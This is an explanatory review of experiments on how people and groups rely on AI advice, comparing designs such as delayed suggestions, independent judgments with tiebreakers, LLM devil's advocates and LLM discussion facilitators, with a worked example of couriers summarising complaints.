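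If people tend to accept an answer once they see it, an interface could make them think first by using a *cognitive forcing function*, a step such as a delay or an extra click that interrupts quick acceptance. Mishra and colleagues report that earlier research found such steps reduce overreliance but require more effort. *Is That Clear?* (2026) adds that people tend to rate them less favourably.

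Bo and colleagues' third design withheld the conclusion and gave people only an argument or the steps of a calculation, so they had to work out which answer it supported. People rejected more bad advice on both tasks. But on the jar task they were also less likely to make any use of good advice, perhaps because some were content with their own estimate and didn't finish the calculation. Working out the advice also took significantly longer.

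A delay could also give people time to form their own view before they see the AI's. Wang and Kuang describe an earlier experiment by Kuang and others in which people looked for usability problems with an AI assistant. Suggestions led to confirmation bias when people saw them before doing their own analysis, but helped people check their work and increased their trust in the assistant when they came afterwards. This supports asking the AI later, but it doesn't show that people caught more of its errors, and more trust is an improvement only if the suggestions deserve it.

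Waiting alone may not stop people from following an AI's mistakes. Mishra and colleagues made everyone spend at least 20 seconds on each car, and people still followed more than half of the AI's wrong verdicts. But the verdict was on the screen the whole time, and there was no comparison group without the 20-second minimum. The couriers would probably gain more from a pause before the AI's answer appears, if they used it to write down what they already think.

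### Designs proposed for teams

Wang and Kuang propose several designs for research teams, based partly on this experiment. No trial has shown whether any of them helps a team reject wrong output.

Their first proposal is to link every theme or summary an LLM writes to the participant quotes behind it. The best evidence for this comes from people working alone. *Is That Clear?* cites an earlier finding that sources helped people reject wrong LLM answers, while explanations made them rely on the answers more. *Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It distinguishes designs that get people to consider the evidence themselves from designs that inform them about the AI system. Quotes from couriers, for example, give people evidence about couriers to consider, while a model's account of its reasoning is mostly evidence about the model.

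Links from the headings to the complaints would help with the couriers' distorted list if somebody used them. The heading "pay" covers 460 complaints, of which 190 are about unpaid waiting. A courier who opened ten of them at random would find about four that mention waiting, and would have about a one in 200 chance of finding none. But no heading leads to the 40 complaints in Polish that a model might skip, so the group would also need the note of excluded material that Wang and Kuang ask for. The count they also suggest, of how often the model applied each theme, would not have helped on its own, because the total of 460 is correct even though the category is badly chosen.

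They also want an LLM's suggestions to appear only on request and to look provisional. A team could decide which stages the model may contribute to. For instance, a senior researcher might keep it out of the first reading so that junior colleagues study the interviews themselves, then allow it later when there are too many categories to manage. The experiment on timing gives some support for waiting until people have done their own analysis. The word "provisional" seems less likely to help, because it resembles a disclaimer and would appear on right and wrong suggestions alike.

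Finally, Wang and Kuang propose a shared mediator that would show all members the same evidence, partly to keep whoever controls the model from dominating the discussion. The shared view needs to include the complaints themselves, so that any courier can challenge the summary by pointing to particular ones. If it showed only the model's categories, all five couriers would start from the same mistake.

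A shared view could make checking more effective, because one person's discovery can correct the whole group. In the experiment with highlighted numbers, about half of the people who saw a doubtful comparison checked it. If five couriers each independently had that chance of checking, at least one would check about 96% of the time. Without highlighting, only about one person in ten checked, which would lower the figure to 43%. Both figures would be lower if each courier assumed that somebody else had already looked, and a courier who found the mistake would still have to persuade the other four.

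## Trials of group procedures and AI facilitators

When one member finds a problem with an AI's suggestion, whether the group changes its decision depends partly on its procedures. Two safeguards that researchers have studied are having members commit to an answer before they see the AI's and assigning someone to object. Researchers have also tested AI facilitators.

### Judging separately from the AI

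A person usually sees an AI's recommendation before deciding. *Beyond AI advice* compares this with the *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

This amounts to a majority vote between two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only when needed. If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the result is right with probability

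p² + 2p(1 − p)a

The first term covers cases where both people would be right, so the AI's answer makes no difference. The second covers cases where only one of them would be right and the AI agrees with that person. With couriers who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the two terms add up to 82.6%.

The comparison uses 10 datasets from earlier studies, with about 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. They judged, for example, whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether a video was fake and whether an offender would be rearrested. Only one of the AIs, which checked news headlines, was a chatbot. For every case, the researchers worked out what the procedure would have decided for each pair of people who had judged it without AI. They then compared these results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

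The procedure was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. Some of the earlier studies had also tested advice with explanations, in 16 versions. The procedure did better than 11 of these, about as well as two and worse than three.

The table shows what happened when the AI disagreed with a person's own judgment.

| Case | Right after seeing AI advice | Right after a tiebreak |
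|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. Tiebreakers sided with the AI much more often when it was right, but they still sided with it in more than half of the cases it got wrong, because people tended to make mistakes on the same cases.

The procedure is a poor defence against the AI's errors, because when the AI was wrong, the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than giving people advice. It was still more accurate overall, because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate. If these differences held for other AIs, the procedure would be more accurate than giving advice whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

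These people were also unusually reluctant to follow advice. By contrast, Shaw and Nave's participants, who could ask a chatbot before answering, followed most of its wrong answers. Separate judgments might stop more of the AI's errors when people follow it that readily, but the reanalysis did not cover this situation.

When the first person was among the least accurate third, the procedure did 17 points better than giving everyone AI advice if the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, but slightly worse if the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third. A group should therefore reserve its most knowledgeable member for settling disagreements, which arose in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

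### When separate judgments don't work

All three comparisons that the procedure lost came from a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. According to the formula, two such people and the AI would be right only 70% of the time, so they would do better to accept the AI's answer. Even couriers who are right 70% of the time would do better to accept the model's answer if it is right more than about 84% of the time.

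*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a companion paper, also describes when the procedure does worse than both a human majority and the AI alone. If errors are independent and the majority vote is among three people, this happens only when people are right less than half the time. That could be the case for questions with a tempting wrong answer, like Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

The procedure also needs a question with fixed options, since two people who each draft a demand will almost never write the same one. People must be able to answer the question without the AI. The couriers could vote separately on two demands, but they can't independently summarize 1,000 complaints they haven't read. They could still use the procedure on smaller questions, such as whether a particular complaint is about unpaid waiting.

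Finally, the researchers in these studies simulated tie-breaking by combining answers that people had already given alone. In a real meeting, the second person might know what the first one thinks or see the AI's answer on a colleague's screen.

### Preparing arguments alone

*Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) proposes that group members prepare separately before they meet to discuss a decision. Each member would first form a view without an LLM, then use one to express their argument more clearly and find support for it, and finally ask it for likely objections.

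The proposal rests on a theory by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that reasoning evolved for argument between people. According to the theory, people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe and at spotting weak reasons offered by others. Confirmation bias can then work as a division of labour. One courier collects everything that favours paid waiting time, another does the same for a higher fee, and each looks for weaknesses in the other's case.

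This only works if members disagree and want to find the right answer. If all five couriers already favour a higher fee, they will arrive with five well-prepared arguments for it and nobody will look for flaws in them. The police in Birmingham showed plenty of confirmation bias, but the advisory group did not challenge them enough.

No trial has tested the proposal, and its second step seems risky. De Jong and colleagues want the LLM to affirm a person's reasoning at first, so that the person is more willing to defend it. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that took people's side kept influencing them even when a banner warned them about it. An LLM asked for supporting evidence may also supply a false fact, which a courier would then present to the meeting as part of their own argument. The first step, forming a view without AI, has better support, since Gor and colleagues'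 trivia teams rarely gave up a right answer they had agreed on before seeing an AI's.

De Jong and colleagues doubt that LLMs make good challengers during the discussion itself. An LLM has no beliefs or stake in the outcome, so its objections can seem artificial, and people may defer to it instead of thinking for themselves.

### An LLM as devil's advocate

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested an LLM that plays devil's advocate in group decisions. They had reason to think groups needed one, because in their earlier experiment groups accepted more wrong AI advice than individuals did. That result is evidence against the idea that discussion alone protects people from an AI's errors.

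Participants in 120 groups, each starting with three members, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone and then saw one from an AI called RiskComp. The group discussed the case, everyone made a final prediction, and the majority's prediction became the group's decision.

The researchers deliberately trained RiskComp, a statistical model, on data that left out Black defendants with relatively few earlier crimes. On the cases in the experiment, it was right 37.5% of the time for those defendants and 62.5% of the time for everyone else. The practice round included none of those defendants, and RiskComp was right on six of eight cases, which gave participants some reason to overestimate its accuracy.

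In most groups, GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate, arguing against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first opinion. Each advocate had two versions. One posted three short criticisms at the start and then stayed silent. The other replied whenever a member argued for the position it opposed.

Only the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp significantly improved the groups' accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points. This gain came mainly from the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on, not from those it performed worst on, and none of the four advocates significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. Chiang and colleagues still take the gain as evidence that groups relied on RiskComp more appropriately.

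The evidence for the gain is also weak. Its p-value was 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers compared four advocates with the control groups on three measures. With 12 comparisons, one result this strong could easily occur by chance.

The advocates that opposed the majority had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the LLM's arguments did not persuade people who already agreed, or that its objections made people less confident and less willing to talk. There were also fewer of these groups, and only 17 had the interactive version, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

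Groups with the successful advocate wrote more in their discussions and were the most accurate, but their members gave the lowest ratings of their own performance. They also rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful than people in groups without an advocate did.

The advocate made mistakes of its own, sometimes repeating an argument or urging people to consider information that the case file did not contain. Because it took time to write, some replies arrived after the conversation had moved on. But it also corrected people who had misread a file, for example by pointing out that a defendant was 21 and not a juvenile. Chiang and colleagues did not measure how the advocate's mistakes affected the groups' decisions.

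### When one member has less power

A devil's advocate might also help by making it easier for someone else to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied this in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a quarter of the promised pay, though in the end everyone was paid the same. Instructions led the seniors to value stability and the junior to prefer more ambitious choices, so that the junior would usually be alone in disagreeing.

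Each group made one decision without AI and one with GPT-4o posting a counterargument after about every eight messages. With the AI, both seniors and juniors were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome. Juniors' average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.1 to 5.0 out of 7. One junior said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion."

The change in psychological safety was not statistically significant, although Lee and colleagues call the results promising. Juniors' average rose only from 3.7 to 4.1, while seniors' stayed around 6. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, contrary AI teammates lowered psychological safety, but participants did not know that a teammate might be an AI. Perhaps people mind objections less when they know an AI is making them, but Lee and colleagues' sample of 12 juniors is too small to show this.

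The decisions had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether they improved. Satisfaction is a poor measure of decision quality, because the most accurate groups in Chiang and colleagues' study thought they had done worst. One senior found the AI useful at first but increasingly ignored it.

### A facilitator that doesn't know the answer

A facilitator can raise objections without always opposing the group. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built a facilitator that raised objections, summarized the discussion and encouraged quiet members to speak. They tested it with a hidden profile task in 138 groups of three.

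The groups had to hire one of three professors. They knew the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings across 10 criteria, such as teaching and publications. Everyone could see the ratings on four criteria, and each member privately saw the ratings on two more. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings and the others had three each, but three of A's four were private. Each member's own information favoured a different candidate.

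The facilitator worked in several steps. Every 10 seconds, the system checked the chat for new messages. If there was one, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment:

- A *summary* scored higher if people were discussing several things at once or repeating themselves.
- A *nudge* to a quiet member scored higher if someone had not spoken for a while or had mentioned no specific ratings.
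- A *devil's advocate* message scored higher if everyone agreed quickly without looking at alternatives.

Each of the three scored lower if the facilitator had recently done it. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of that type in fewer than 75 words. The system then checked the chat again. If somebody had posted in the meantime, it discarded the message and started over. This avoided the late replies that had been a problem with Chiang and colleagues' advocate.

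In a third of the groups, everyone saw the facilitator's messages. In another third, each member had a facilitator whose messages nobody else could see. The remaining groups had no facilitator. All three members chose candidate A in 32.6% of the groups without a facilitator and in 56.5% of the groups with either kind of facilitator.

Much of this gain came from more agreement. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, so one with two members right and one wrong counted as a failure. The paper's odds ratios for unanimity make it possible to work out how all the groups voted:

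| Facilitator | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared | 26 | 12 | 8 |

Half the groups without a facilitator stayed divided, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others. When groups agreed, they were right about two thirds of the time in all three conditions. The facilitator therefore seems to have helped more by getting groups to agree, usually on the right candidate, than by making the groups that agreed more likely to be right. That still benefits couriers who must settle on one demand. But some of the divided groups may have had a majority for candidate A, and the gain might have been smaller if majorities had counted as group decisions.

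The shared facilitator also helped people exchange information. Its groups mentioned an average of 2.3 private ratings of candidate A, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant increase, although they chose correctly just as often. Participants rated the shared facilitator more highly on seven of eight questions, and some of those with private facilitators disliked not knowing what the others had been told.

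The facilitator had access to a candidate's ratings only if someone mentioned them. However, its instructions specified which criteria each member had private information about, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. A facilitator in the couriers' meeting would not have been told that one of them had spoken to the company last week. The experiment can't show which of the three interventions helped, because every facilitated group had access to all of them. Nearly everyone saw a summary, but fewer people received nudges or devil's advocate messages.

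### More information, but no better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a larger hidden profile experiment. In it, 281 groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw an opening message asking them to share what they knew, some had another participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Its job was to make sure that everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons.

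GPT-4o was good at drawing out information. The groups it facilitated mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of unassisted groups. It was more persistent than the human facilitators, addressing a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% of theirs. Some participants appreciated the prompting, but one felt singled out.

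Only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help and 30% of those with a human facilitator. These differences could be due to chance. The true effect of GPT-4o could be anywhere from a fall of about 23 percentage points to a rise of about 6, so a gain as large as the 24 points that Córdova and colleagues found is unlikely here.

A lack of facts only partly explains why the groups failed. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 63% would have chosen the best city if they had counted the advantages and disadvantages they mentioned. Every member's own information had favoured the same wrong city, and facts about that city were more strongly linked to the final choice than facts about the best one. GPT-4o brought more facts into the discussion but did not change how people weighed them.

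### Dividing money between charities

Many group decisions have no right answer, but a facilitator might still help people agree. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 879 people in total, in which groups of three divided real donations between charities. Each group had three five-minute discussions, each covering three charities.

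The first study compared facilitators based on three different models. The second, with 675 people, compared discussions that had no facilitator to discussions led by one of two AI facilitators. One mainly summarized, while the other looked for problems, such as people agreeing without giving reasons, and asked questions to address them. Neither significantly increased agreement, but participants preferred having a facilitator.

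Agreement had little room to increase because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after the first discussion. Groups that agreed more had more say in where the money went, so members had a reason to compromise even without a facilitator.

People who liked the facilitators often said the facilitators made the discussion more inclusive. But quiet members did not say more. Members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and people wrote slightly fewer messages. They may have felt heard because the facilitator repeated their points, and feeling heard can be valuable in itself.

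The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. Overall agreement did not reveal this effect, because a group can agree just as closely on a different division.

Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. For example, if one courier casually suggested asking for two euros more per delivery and the facilitator listed that figure among the options, the others might start bargaining from it. This is plausible, but the facilitator that asked questions produced the larger shift, so repetition may not be the whole explanation. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and because there was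 no right answer, a shift in donations is not necessarily an error.

### Why the three trials disagree

The experiments differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues | Parisi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per group | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Right answer | Yes, found by counting | Yes, found by weighing facts | None |
| Members' information at first | Favoured different candidates | Favoured the same wrong city | Did not favour a particular division |
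| When the AI posted | When its score was above 70 | Every 90 seconds | About once a minute |
| Main result | More groups unanimous and right | More facts, no better decisions | No more agreement |

The members' starting information probably matters most. In the hiring task, one member's information pointed to the right candidate, and the disagreement gave everyone a reason to compare information. In the city task, no member started with information that favoured the best city, so someone had to abandon a shared first impression. The five couriers in the earlier hidden profile example are in this harder position because they all prefer the higher fee at first.

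The hiring groups could also use what they learned more easily. They knew that the candidate with the most exceptional ratings was the correct choice, so a good summary was nearly enough to identify that person. Alsobay and colleagues' groups had to decide for themselves how to weigh friendly residents against high humidity. The hiring groups could also earn a bonus for a correct choice, while the others received a flat payment.

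The facilitators also differed. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model that had information about who knew what and could challenge an early consensus. GPT-4o collected pros and cons but was not instructed to argue for a neglected city. Timing may also have played a part, since some participants in the GPT-4o groups found its regular messages repetitive and felt rushed. Message length probably didn't matter, because GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, close to the other facilitator's limit of 75.

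Nobody has varied these features one at a time. Córdova and colleagues suggest a harder test of their facilitator, using groups whose members all start out favouring the same wrong candidate. This would be a useful next experiment.

### Facilitators that make mistakes

None of these three trials tested what happens when the facilitator is wrong, either by planting errors in its messages or by comparing groups that received accurate summaries with groups that received faulty ones. Córdova and colleagues told their model not to invent ratings, but this does not guarantee accuracy. The nearest evidence comes from Zvelebilova and colleagues' puzzle teams, who spent time on useless clues, but that assistant gave hints about the answer and did not summarize what people had said.

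In the hiring task, Candidate A led by a single exceptional rating. If the facilitator's summary listed A's teaching as "good" instead of "exceptional", all three candidates would be tied. Only one group member had the teaching ratings, so only that person could recognize the mistake without rereading the chat. Any of the three members could catch an error about citations, which were on everyone's information sheet. Researchers could plant each kind of error in different groups and count how often someone objected.
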